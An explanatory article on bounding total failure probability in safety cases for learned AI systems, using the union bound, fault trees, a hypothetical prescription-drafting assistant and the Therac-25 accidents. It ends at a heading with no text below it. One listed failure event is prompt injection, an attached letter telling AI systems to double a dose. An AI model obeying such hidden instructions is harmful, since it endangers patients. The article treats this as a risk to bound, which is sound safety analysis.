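# Using the Union Bound in an AI Safety Case: When Listed Failure Probabilities Can Be Added Up for Learned Systems

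## What is the union bound, and why does it work for randomized algorithms?

The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Computer scientists use it to prove that randomized algorithms, which make some of their choices at random, rarely fail. If an algorithm can fail in a thousand ways, each with a probability below one in a billion, its probability of failing is below one in a million, whether or not the failures are independent.

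A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) splits the definition into argument, evidence, objective and scope. The objective must be that the system is safe enough, and showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests does not meet it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts test results, comparisons with a baseline, expert judgment, records from real use and explanations of how a model works inside as evidence.

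A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that its designers wrote. Examples include chatbots and the software that driverless cars use to recognize pedestrians. Engineers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, but the system's response to a given input depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A programmer can find out how a sorting program treats an empty list by reading its code, but can learn little of that kind by reading the numbers inside a trained network. Much of what people know about how such networks fail comes from trying them out.

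A safety case for a learned system could follow the form of a proof about a randomized algorithm by listing the ways the system can cause harm, finding an upper limit on the probability of each, and adding these limits. *Safety Cases* (2024), which adapts the failure analysis of conventional engineering to AI, already comes close. In its approach, developers first replace the vague claim that their system will not cause a catastrophe with specific unacceptable outcomes. They then divide the system into subsystems, and they may give each node of the resulting argument a probability and combine these into an estimate of the overall risk. The hard part is justifying the probabilities, and proofs about randomized algorithms show what that involves.

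### The inequality and its proof

A random process, such as the roll of a die, has a set of possible outcomes. Each outcome has a nonnegative probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. An event is any set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes in it. For a fair die, the event "the roll is even" is the set {2, 4, 6} and has probability 1/2. The union of several events is the set of outcomes that belong to at least one of them, so the union happens exactly when at least one of the events happens.

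Kleinberg and Tardos note in their textbook chapter *Randomized Algorithms* that the probabilities of the outcomes are part of the statement of the problem. Someone who writes 1/6 next to each face of a die is specifying that the die is fair, not deriving it from anything more basic.

For any events A1, A2, ..., Am, the union bound is

P(A1 or A2 or ... or Am) ≤ P(A1) + P(A2) + ... + P(Am).

To prove it, compare how often each side counts an outcome. The left side counts every outcome that lies in at least one of the events, and counts it once. The right side counts the same outcomes, each as many times as there are events containing it, which is at least once. Since no outcome has a negative probability, the right side cannot be smaller. (This is the proof for finitely many outcomes; the inequality also holds when there are infinitely many.)

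The two sides differ only through repeated counting, so the bound is exact when no two of the events can happen together and loose when events overlap. On a fair die, rolling an even number has probability 1/2 and rolling at least five has probability 1/3. The sum, 5/6, is larger than the true probability of the union, 2/3, because it counts the six twice. The birthday problem shows the same effect on a larger scale. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, and each pair shares a birthday with probability 1/365, which gives a sum of 0.69. The true probability that some pair shares a birthday is 0.51. With 60 people the sum reaches 4.8, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

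The proof does not require the events to be independent. Events are independent when the probability of any group of them happening together is the product of their separate probabilities. Motwani and Raghavan (1995) value the bound for this reason. In the chapter *Moments and Deviations* of their standard textbook, *Randomized Algorithms*, they write that it "assumes nothing about the dependencies between the events", so the analyst does not have to work them out.

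Suppose a hundred events each have a probability of 0.001. The union bound on the probability that at least one occurs is 0.1. If the events are independent, the true probability is 0.095, so establishing independence would barely lower the estimate. If they always happen together, the true probability is 0.001 and the bound is a hundred times too high. Subtracting the overlaps gives a tighter estimate, but this requires knowing how often the events coincide. When nobody knows, the sum is the cautious choice. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies the same reasoning to expected losses. If the combined loss is that of the worst route to harm that occurs, its expected value lies between the largest expected loss from any single route and the total over all routes. The framework uses the total as the safe bound when the overlap is unknown.

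### A million requests and a million servers

Suppose a company has a million servers and a million requests arrive at once. A central scheduler could give each server exactly one request, but it would have to communicate with every server. Sending each request to a server chosen uniformly and independently at random needs less communication, but some servers will get no requests while others get several. The company wants to know how many requests the busiest server is likely to receive. CS 70's *Three Killer Applications* (2026), a set of lecture notes from Berkeley, gives the following proof for any number n of requests and the same number of servers.

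Fix one server and a number k. If this server receives k or more requests, then some group of k requests must all have gone to it. A particular group of k requests all goes there with probability 1/n^k, because each request has a chance of 1/n and the choices are independent. The number of possible groups is n(n−1)...(n−k+1)/k!, which is at most n^k/k!. (The symbol k! stands for the product 1 × 2 × ... × k.) The union bound, applied to the groups, gives

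P(a given server receives k or more requests) ≤ (n^k / k!) × (1 / n^k) = 1/k!.

For k = 15 the factorial is 1,307,674,368,000, so the probability is under 8 in 10^13.

We can apply the union bound again, this time across the servers. The event "some server receives 15 or more requests" is the union of a million events, one per server, each with probability under 8 in 10^13. These probabilities add up to less than 8 in 10^7, which is below one in a million. The company can therefore build each server to handle 14 simultaneous requests and expect an overload in fewer than one in a million such batches.

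The loads of different servers are not independent. If one server has received 15 requests, only 999,985 are left for all the others. A direct calculation of the largest load would have to account for this dependence across a million servers, but the union bound makes that unnecessary. The factor 1/n^k in the proof does require that the server for each request be chosen independently, and the company knows this is true because it designed the system that way.

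The choice of k matters a great deal, as the sum for other values of k shows.

| Load k | Bound for one server, 1/k! | Sum over a million servers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000025 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.0000028 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.00000028 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.0000000021 | 0.0021 |
| 15 | 0.00000000000076 | 0.00000076 |

Up to k = 9 the sum exceeds 1 and gives no useful bound, but within a few more steps it is tiny. Most of this drop reflects a real fall in the probability that some server receives at least k requests. On average, about ten of the million servers receive 8 or more requests, so no argument could show that a load of 8 is unlikely. Motwani and Raghavan's general theorem gives a similar threshold. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, no server receives more than 3 ln n / ln ln n requests, rounded up, which is 16 for a million servers.

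Kleinberg and Tardos find the same abrupt change in a different problem, in which n processes compete for a database that admits one at a time. In every round, each process tries to access the database with probability 1/n, and if two or more try at once, none gets in. After roughly 2.7n rounds, the proof shows only that the chance a given process is still waiting is at most about 0.37, and adding up n such bounds is useless. After 2 ln n times as many rounds, the chance for each process is at most 1/n², so the sum over all n processes is at most 1/n.

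The million events in the server proof are all alike, but other proofs add up failures of different kinds, which is closer to what a safety case would need. The algorithm LazySelect, which Motwani and Raghavan analyse in the chapter *Moments and Deviations*, finds the number of a given rank in a long list, such as the median, without sorting the whole list. It draws a random sample, picks two members that should lie a little below and a little above the target, and sorts only the numbers in the list that fall between them. This can go wrong if the target lies outside that range or if the range contains too many numbers to sort quickly. Motwani and Raghavan bound the probability of each of these "failure modes", a term safety engineers also use, and add the bounds. The algorithm checks for both failures and starts again if it finds either, so a failure makes it run longer but never produces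 a wrong answer.

### Where the guarantee comes from

We can prove that the servers will cope without studying the requests, because all the probability in the proof comes from the company's own random choices. Motwani and Raghavan make the same point about a randomized sorting program. Its expected running time holds for every input because it depends only on the program's random choices, not on any assumption about what people will ask it to sort. They distinguish this from the probabilistic analysis of an algorithm, in which the analyst assumes a distribution of inputs and the algorithm itself may make no random choices. The results of that analysis are only as reliable as the assumed distribution.

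*An introduction to randomized algorithms* (Karp, 1991) describes the advantage of randomization in terms of a game. One player chooses the algorithm, and an adversary chooses the input on which it performs worst. If the algorithm acts at random, the adversary cannot predict what it will do with a given input, and so has trouble finding an input on which it does badly.

The guarantee covers any input chosen without knowledge of the algorithm's random choices, but no others. Suppose the company assigns requests to servers using a randomly chosen function of their content, and an attacker learns the function. The attacker can then write a million requests that all go to the same server, so the one-in-a-million bound no longer applies.

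Motwani and Raghavan show how the timing of an adversary's choices affects the management of a cache, a small fast memory with room for k items. They measure the ratio of an algorithm's fetches from slow memory to those of an ideal algorithm that knows all the requests in advance. If the adversary fixes the requests beforehand, a randomized algorithm can keep this ratio to roughly the logarithm of k. If the adversary picks each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier moves, and the comparison is still with the best possible result in hindsight, no randomized algorithm can get the ratio below k, which algorithms without randomness already achieve.

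The proofs also come with complete lists of failures. Kleinberg and Tardos describe the usual pattern, in which the analyst writes down a set of "bad events" such that, if none of them occurs, the algorithm gives the right answer. This implication is a lemma that has to be proved. For the servers the proof is immediate, since "some server is overloaded" means the same as "server 1 is overloaded, or server 2 is, and so on". For LazySelect it takes a few lines, because if the target lies between the markers and the stretch between them is short, then sorting that stretch finds the target quickly. The lemma covers only the algorithm as it stands on paper, not a broken network cable or a defective source of randomness. Defective randomness is a real concern because, as Karp observes, physical sources tend to produce correlated bits.

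Each probability in these proofs is calculated, and the calculation is no harder for a rare failure than for a common one. The figure of 8 in 10^13, for example, follows from the rule that each request goes to any given server with probability 1/n, so it can be obtained without running any servers.

Finally, the designer can often make the probability of an error as small as they like by running the algorithm more times. The classic example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large odd number n is prime. The test writes n − 1 as d × 2^s, with d odd, and picks a random number a, called the base. It raises a to the power d, then squares the result up to s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n at each step. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. Any other result proves that n is composite (not prime).

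For n = 91, d = 45 and s = 1. With base 2 the remainder is 57, so 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). With base 10 the remainder is 90, so 91 passes as if it were prime. For any odd composite number greater than 9, at most a quarter of the possible bases give this false result, so one round with a random base misses the number with probability at most 1/4. Each round draws its base independently, so k rounds all miss it with probability at most 4^−k. This is below one in a million for ten rounds and below one in a trillion for twenty.

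Repetition works well with the union bound because the sum grows in proportion to the number of events on the list, while each term shrinks by a factor of four with every round. A program that tests a million numbers, with twenty rounds for each, has a probability below one in a million of letting even one composite number through, and ten more rounds offset a list a million times as long. This requires the rounds to be independent, which fresh random bases guarantee and repeated questions to a learned system do not. The bases must also be random, because for any fixed list of bases, some composite numbers pass with every one, and an adversary may look for such a number.

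The figure 4^−k is also easy to misread. It is the probability that a composite number passes the test. The probability that a passing number is composite can be quite different, because it depends on where the numbers come from. If all the submitted numbers are composite, then every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the program runs.

### Four requirements for a safety case

To carry the method over to a learned system, let A1, ..., Am be failure events, meaning listed ways for the system to go wrong, each defined so that its probability has a meaning. Let b1, ..., bm be upper limits on their probabilities, and let B be the total probability of harm that the people responsible are willing to tolerate. The safety case then needs every step of this line:

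P(harm) ≤ P(A1 or ... or Am) ≤ P(A1) + ... + P(Am) ≤ b1 + ... + bm ≤ B.

The second inequality is the union bound, and it always holds. Everything else has to be earned.

The union bound requires a common distribution, which means that each P in the line must refer to the same random process, here the system in actual use. The company with the servers met this requirement by making the random choices itself. A chatbot developer does not choose what people will type, and a failure rate from a laboratory test applies to the process that generated the test questions. If one limit comes from that test and another from a trial with volunteers, adding them does not give an upper limit on the probability that either failure occurs, whether in the test, in the trial or in actual use.

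The first inequality holds if at least one listed failure event has occurred whenever harm occurs. This condition is called coverage, and it serves the same purpose as the lemma about bad events. A single route to harm that nobody thought of can make coverage fail, even if the list is long and every entry is well studied.

The third inequality requires an event bound for each failure event, meaning a justified upper limit on that event's probability. A best estimate is not enough, because a sum of estimates can be lower than the true total. For an algorithm, we can calculate the limit from the algorithm's rules, as in the calculation that gave 1/k!. A trained network has no comparable rule to calculate from, so its event bounds have to be justified in another way.

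Under the last inequality, the sum must be within the risk budget B, the tolerated total, which developers divide among the failure events. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating and monitoring the risks of AI systems, includes a simple way of dividing it, which spreads a total failure probability δ equally over three components and T time steps, so that each component gets δ/(3T) at each step. If δ is one in a thousand and T is a thousand, each share is one in three million. The share in the server proof was far smaller, one in 10^12 for each server. Raising k from 14 to 15 met it by dividing every term by fifteen.

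## How does a safety case become a sum of failure probabilities?

Engineers of aircraft controls and nuclear plants have long started with a tolerated level of risk and then identified the separate failures that could contribute to it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual steps. Engineers describe the system's operating environment and what the system must do there. They look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm, and write safety requirements that include acceptable failure rates. After checking that these requirements address every hazard, they design and build the system, verify that it meets the requirements, and present the whole argument as a safety case.

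Hazards depend on a system's surroundings, so this work needs a specific use. American regulators certify whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and assess software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A general-purpose language model has no such setting until someone builds a product with it, so Bloomfield and Rushby assign the early steps to the product's developers. The example below is such a product, and all its numbers are invented.

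### A target for a prescription assistant

A group of clinics uses a language model to draft prescription renewals. The model reads the patient's record and any attached letters, then writes an order for the drug and the dose. A separate program checks the order against the patient's other drugs. A doctor signs the orders in large batches, so quickly that the safety case can't assume the doctor will notice a mistake.

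The unacceptable outcome is a harmful order, defined as one that a panel of pharmacists would judge likely to injure the patient. The target is at most 1 harmful order in 10,000. If the clinics renew 2,000 prescriptions a day, meeting the target means an average of at most one harmful order every five days.

The failure probabilities here all use the same distribution, in which one order is picked at random from those the assistant will draft in these clinics over the coming year. A failure rate per patient would have to be converted to a rate per order before it could be added to the sum.

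### Fault trees and cut sets

To build a fault tree, an engineer starts with the unacceptable outcome, called the top event, and writes its immediate causes beneath it, connected to it by a gate. An OR gate means the upper event happens if at least one of the lower events does, and an AND gate means it happens only if all of them do. The engineer then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events whose probabilities seem possible to bound.

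For the assistant, the top event "harmful order" sits above an OR gate with four inputs:

- The assistant misreads the record, for example by taking an old dose for the current one.
- A dangerous interaction between two drugs gets through.
- The assistant obeys instructions hidden in a document, such as a line in an attached letter that tells AI systems to double the dose.
- Harm comes about by any route not listed, which is the residual event.

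The drug interaction has an AND gate beneath it because it goes undetected only if the assistant overlooks it and the checking program doesn't flag it.

A cut set is a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event makes it insufficient. The assistant's tree has four minimal cut sets. Three contain a single event, and the fourth contains the assistant's oversight and the program's silence. The top event happens exactly when every event in at least one minimal cut set happens, so the minimal cut sets can serve as the failure events in the union bound.

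The engineer finds the cut sets of a larger tree by working down from the top. An OR gate adds separate entries to the list, and an AND gate merges entries. Suppose the clinics hire a pharmacist to review every order. A harmful order then requires that one of the four original failures occurs and that the pharmacist misses it, so the pharmacist's miss joins all four cut sets. Because the cut sets now share a member, they are not independent, but the union bound still applies. Merging can also make the list long, since an AND gate over two OR gates with ten inputs each produces a hundred pairs.

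Reliability engineers estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. They call this the rare-event approximation, and it is the same sum as the union bound. The exact formula adds the probabilities of the single cut sets, subtracts those of all pairs happening together, adds those of all triples, and so on. The approximation keeps only the single cut sets. When failures are rare and roughly independent, the omitted terms are small. With the assistant's budget, given below, the pairs would together have a probability of about 3.5 in a billion, compared with a total of 1 in 10,000 for the single cut sets. If cut sets often happen together, the sum overestimates the probability of the top event, but it is never too low.

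Probabilities multiply inside an AND gate, so the union bound does not help there. Suppose the assistant overlooks a dangerous interaction in at most 1 order in 1,000, and the checking program misses at most 1 in 50 of the interactions the assistant overlooked. The cut set then has a probability of at most 2 in 100,000. The 1 in 50 figure has to come from cases in which the assistant has already failed, because the assistant and the checking program may be weak on the same unusual drugs.

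### Dividing the budget

The target of 1 in 10,000 is the same as 10 in 100,000, which the clinics divide as follows.

| Failure event | Share of the risk budget, per 100,000 orders |
|---|---|
| The assistant misreads the record | 3 |
| A dangerous drug interaction gets past the assistant and the checking program | 2 |
| The assistant obeys instructions hidden in a document | 1 |
| Residual event: harm by any other route | 4 |
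| Total | 10 |

These shares are goals, and the team still has to justify an event bound for each row. Only the sum has to meet the target. If the evidence supports a bound of 1 for misread records, the team can give the remaining 2 to another row. If the evidence supports only a bound of 5, the total rises to 12 and the safety case fails. The team could then improve the assistant, add a barrier such as the pharmacist, or exclude patients with long and confusing records. Excluding patients changes the mix of orders, so the team would have to recheck the other bounds.

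The fourth row, the residual event, includes any harm that the first three miss, so coverage holds by definition. The difficulty is in justifying its bound of 4 in 100,000 without knowing everything the event contains. Some of its contents are ordinary failures in running a worldwide service, such as a faulty software update. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that these "will also consume a risk budget" and leave less for the AI itself.

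### How AI safety cases adapted the method

*Safety Cases* offered an early version for AI in 2024. It follows failure modes and effects analysis, a technique that starts from what could go wrong in each part of a system and traces the consequences upwards, where a fault tree starts from the harm. Its six steps are:

1. Define the whole system, including other software and the people involved, and the setting in which it will run.
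2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the model.
4. Divide the system into subsystems.
5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one.

The last two steps amount to an OR gate, because harm comes either from one subsystem alone or from several acting together. The paper's example threshold is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole deployment period, and a probability for the whole period cannot be added to a probability per order.

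Assumptions about the setting also use up the budget. Suppose the bound on hidden instructions holds only if clinic staff alone can attach documents. By the union bound, the probability of harm is at most the probability that this assumption fails plus the probability that harm occurs while it holds. If outsiders attach a document to 1 order in 1,000, the first term alone is 100 in 100,000, ten times the budget. The team would then have to study how the assistant handles outsiders' documents rather than assume there are none.

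Later templates moved from trees of failures to trees of claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a template by Goemans and colleagues for the risk that an AI model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The template's main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It is supported by two further claims, that the system would not significantly help attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Much of the evidence comes from tests of what the model can do. Such tests are suited to finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, but they do not give a frequency of failure that could go into a sum.

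*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives two further reasons for departing from the classical form. For many tasks nobody has a reliable record of the right answers, so developers argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Many products also depend on a model that another company can update without notice, so the template provides for continual revision. A comparison can still enter the sum, but only if somebody has measured the baseline failure rate, because otherwise there is no number to add. For example, if the doctors alone wrote at most 6 harmful orders in 100,000 and the assistant adds at most 3, the bound is 9 in 100,000.

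### An emergency brake that must see through glare

Among the AI proposals, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) comes closest to a classical risk budget. Levy and Perl want regulators to set a tolerated failure probability and a range of disturbances, and developers to show by statistical testing that their system stays within both. Their example is an automatic emergency brake's pedestrian-recognition system. They adopt the aviation figure of 10^-9, or one failure in a billion hours of operation, and divide it among three conditions: glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise in the sensor. This is a proof of concept, and they don't say how large each share should be or certify a real system.

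The testing method starts with an image that the network classifies correctly. It adds random disturbances of limited size and records the highest confidence the network gives any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses it to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. Averaging over many images and adding a margin for sampling error gives an estimate for the whole category. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not hold when the scores do not follow a normal distribution.

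They combine the conditions by weighting each failure probability by w, the share of operating time during which the condition is present:

P(failure) ≈ w(glare) × P(failure | glare) + w(scratches) × P(failure | scratches) + w(noise) × P(failure | noise) ≤ 10^-9.

The vertical bar means "given", so P(failure | glare) is the probability of failure given glare. Thermal noise is always present and has weight 1.

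The weights allow higher failure rates under rarer conditions. Suppose glare is present 5% of the time and scratches 1%, and each condition gets a third of the budget. The permitted failure rate per hour is then about 7 in a billion under glare, 33 in a billion with a scratched lens, and 0.33 in a billion for thermal noise.

Levy and Perl give the sum as an approximation (≈) of the failure probability, but a safety case needs it to be an upper bound (≤). Whether it is one depends on what the conditional probabilities measure. Suppose P(failure | glare) is the failure rate on the road whenever there is glare, whatever else is happening. Multiplying it by the weight for glare gives the probability that there is glare and the system fails. Thermal noise is always present, so every failure occurs under at least one of the conditions, and the union bound applies even when conditions overlap. But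 the noise term is then already the system's total failure rate, and the other two terms only make the bound looser.

If the simulations apply one disturbance at a time, they instead measure the failure rate under glare with a clean lens and the failure rate with a scratched lens in gentle light. Neither rate covers low sun on a scratched lens, although scratches scatter light and could make glare much worse. If glare and scratches occur independently, with the frequencies above, they coincide 0.05% of the time. If the system failed once per 100,000 hours in those conditions, the sum would leave out 5 failures per billion hours, which is five times the whole budget.

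One repair is to divide operating time into cases that cannot overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, do this for an argument about two hazards, with separate parts for the first alone, the second alone, and both together or anything else. The brake would have four cases: noise only, noise with glare, noise with scratches, and all three. The weighted sum of the failure rates in these cases is exact, and it becomes an upper bound if the developers use upper limits for the weights and the failure rates. However, the number of cases doubles with each new condition, so twenty conditions that come and go would need more than a million cases.

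The other way is to show that the conditions do not aggravate each other, meaning that the failure rate under any combination is no higher than the sum of the rates under its members alone. The one-at-a-time sum is then a true upper bound, because replacing each combination's failure rate with the sum of its members' rates cannot lower the total. After this replacement, the rate for glare alone appears once for every combination that includes glare. The weights of those combinations add up to the total time with glare, which is the weight in the formula. The developers could test this property directly, but only by simulating combinations.

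Even then, the sum would leave out some failures. The procedure starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so pedestrians it fails to recognize in a clean image need their own term, as do fog, snow and everything else outside the tested disturbances. The units also have to match. The test gives a probability per disturbed image, but the budget is per hour, and a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. Determining how much testing a figure like 10^-9 would require is a separate problem.

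### Adding up doubts about the premises

Safety cases can also use the union bound to add up doubts about the steps of an argument instead of frequencies of failure. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. A theorem in the logic of probability states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

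An argument is valid if the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, then at least one premise must be false, so

P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(at least one premise is false) ≤ sum of the premises' uncertainties.

Validity has the same role here as coverage has for failure events. The lottery paradox, which Adams and Levine discuss, shows how small doubts add up. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% certain, as is the same statement about every other ticket. Together the thousand statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Their uncertainties add up to exactly 1, which is also the uncertainty of the conclusion, so the bound cannot be improved in this case.

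Arguments from testing are not logically valid on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Similarly, a thousand correct prescriptions support the claim that the assistant is reliable but don't prove it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add the missing premise, which they call a side-claim. When an argument goes through a system's hazards one by one, the side-claim is that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. The doubt about the conclusion is then at most the sum of the doubts about the premises, including the side-claim. This "sum of doubts" calculation was part of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases.

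Barrett and colleagues applied this method to one claim in the cyberattack case, that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and shut the system down within one more. Barrett and colleagues used illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for these steps. With further doubts about the side-claims, the total doubt exceeded 100%, so the guaranteed confidence was zero. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, each of its seven components would need about 99.3%, since 5% doubt split evenly among seven components is about 0.7% each.

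Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this method assumes the claims are independent. Only their alternative, multiplying the confidences together, needs that assumption, and it requires almost the same confidence in each claim, 99.27% instead of 99.29%. The requirement is so high because of the number of claims, not because the method is cautious about how they are related.

Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the sum of doubts for general use in 2025 because it ignores why an argument has several parts. If two methods of checking a program support the same claim, either may catch what the other misses, so a further check ought to raise confidence, but the sum of doubts counts it as one more thing that could be wrong. They calculate that three supporting claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% guarantee only 55% confidence in the conclusion under the sum of doubts, but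 give 99.7% if they are independent lines of evidence for the same thing. This objection does not affect an argument that needs all its premises. When nobody knows how the doubts in such an argument are related, the sum of doubts gives the highest confidence that can be guaranteed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A sum of failure probabilities describes the system's risk, while a sum of doubts describes how likely the argument about that risk is to be wrong. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety claim to a weather forecast. The forecast may itself be a probability, and how often the forecaster is wrong is a separate matter. For the assistant, the computed risk is 1 harmful order in 10,000, and the doubt is the chance that the argument for this figure does not hold.

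Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two. A calculated risk is the probability of harm on the condition that the argument is sound, so the overall probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

In their example, a report gives a probability of one in a billion for a catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's probability of the catastrophe is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

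Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument in the prescription safety case is unsound. The result then depends on how often the assistant would write harmful orders if the argument were unsound.

| Harm rate if the argument is unsound | Overall probability of a harmful order |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 51 in 10,000 |

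If the argument is unsound and 1 order in 100 is harmful, the doubt contributes five times the whole risk budget, and how the budget is divided into 3, 2, 1 and 4 hardly affects the total. The system may still be safe when the argument is unsound, as in the first row, but the target is already so low that being wrong about it will usually mean more harm. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it.

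A doubt of 5% is reasonable. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular case, and errors of calculation. As evidence on calculation errors, they cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. For risk analysts, they consider one mistake in a thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. By the union bound, a safety case with fifty such calculations could then have up to a 5% chance of containing a calculation mistake. That figure excludes flaws in the theory or model, though not every calculation mistake would matter.

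If the harm rate is 1 in 100 when the argument fails, keeping the doubt's contribution to a tenth of the assistant's budget would require a total doubt of at most 0.1%, or about 0.014% for each of seven premises. Ord and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, a second argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, independently of each other, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%, and the contribution falls from 5 in 10,000 to 0.25 in 10,000. This calculation does require independence, and two arguments that rely on the same test results are not independent.

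## Can the list of failure events be complete?

The clinics in the prescription example set aside 4 in 100,000 orders for the residual event. Let R stand for this event, in which harm occurs but none of the listed failure events A1, ..., Am does. Whenever harm occurs, either a listed event has occurred or R has, so

P(harm) ≤ P(A1) + ... + P(Am) + P(R).

This is true for every list, however poor. If the list is empty, R is the same event as harm, and the inequality reduces to P(harm) ≤ P(harm). The team still has to justify a bound on P(R), which takes the same knowledge as showing that the list was complete enough.

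Suppose a pharmacist thinks of a new route to harm, in which the assistant confuses two patients with the same name, and the team lists it with a bound of 1 in 100,000. Although R has become smaller, this does not justify cutting the residual share from 4 to 3 to make room for the new row. The bound is only an upper limit, so name confusion may never happen, and the other unlisted harm could still reach 4 in 100,000. If the 4 was only a guess, discovering a route that nobody had considered is a reason to raise it.

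The framework *R-BED* has a sensible rule for the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Developers must record either an upper bound on that risk or an explicit statement that they cannot give one, rather than leaving the figure at zero without comment.

### Three ways to close a list

Some lists are complete because someone has proved it. For the million servers the proof was immediate, and R is impossible.

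A list of failure events can also be complete if the specification is small. Suppose the assistant can't write free text and only fills in a form with five fields: patient, drug, dose, frequency and duration. Five events, one for a wrong entry in each field, cover every harmful order, whatever caused the mistake. (If the patient should no longer take the drug, the drug field is wrong.) This works because the team has listed effects instead of causes, but it makes the event bounds harder to justify. "Wrong dose" includes doses that are wrong because of a misread record, a hidden instruction, a software fault or something nobody has imagined, so evidence about any single cause is not enough. A fault tree built from causes has narrower events that are easier to test, but there is no guarantee that it includes all of them. The five-event list also stops being complete if somebody adds a comment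 box to the form.

Most lists of causes end when the experts run out of ideas. This is evidence that a list is complete only to the extent that the experts would have thought of any missing cause. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* similarly criticizes safety cases for the most capable AI models for presenting a system as safe because its developers could not find problems with it before release. The paper points out that a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the argument. Aerospace engineers look for hazards from the first design until the system goes out of service.

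### A fault tree without software errors

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that relied on a computer to set up and check its beam. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The physicist at the hospital where the first overdose happened estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

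*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a fault tree that AECL drew up for the machine in 1983. The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10^-11 and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10^-9. AECL justified neither number in its report. The analysts excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The only causes of computer error they considered were faulty hardware and random disturbances such as alpha particles.

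The tree therefore included the right events, and a residual event at the top would not have helped, because an overdose from the wrong energy was on the list. The missing causes were one level down, under an event that AECL had listed and bounded. The number above any OR gate in a fault tree is an upper bound only if the gate has a complete set of inputs or a residual event of its own.

Programming errors turned out to be a serious hazard. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake, quickly corrected the entry to electrons, and started the treatment. Parts of the program shared data without proper coordination, so a fast correction could leave the machine with a dangerous mix of settings from the two modes. The older Therac-20 had related software errors, but it also had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe, and nobody was injured.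 AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

The company also misjudged its repairs. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it suspected a faulty switch, redesigned the part, and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. But it could not reproduce the fault and admitted that it was not sure of the cause, and four more overdoses followed.

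A second safety analysis, in 1988, gave every kind of software event the same failure rate, 10^-4 per hour, which AECL derived from the machine's history. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, an account of this work, compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. But it approves of the analysts' decisions to treat any combination of software faults as one event and not to count on the software to limit the damage. AECL also added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. An interlock that checks the beam itself protects against every error that produces the wrong beam, including errors that nobody has listed, so the completeness of the list matters less.

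### What the Space Shuttle's record adds

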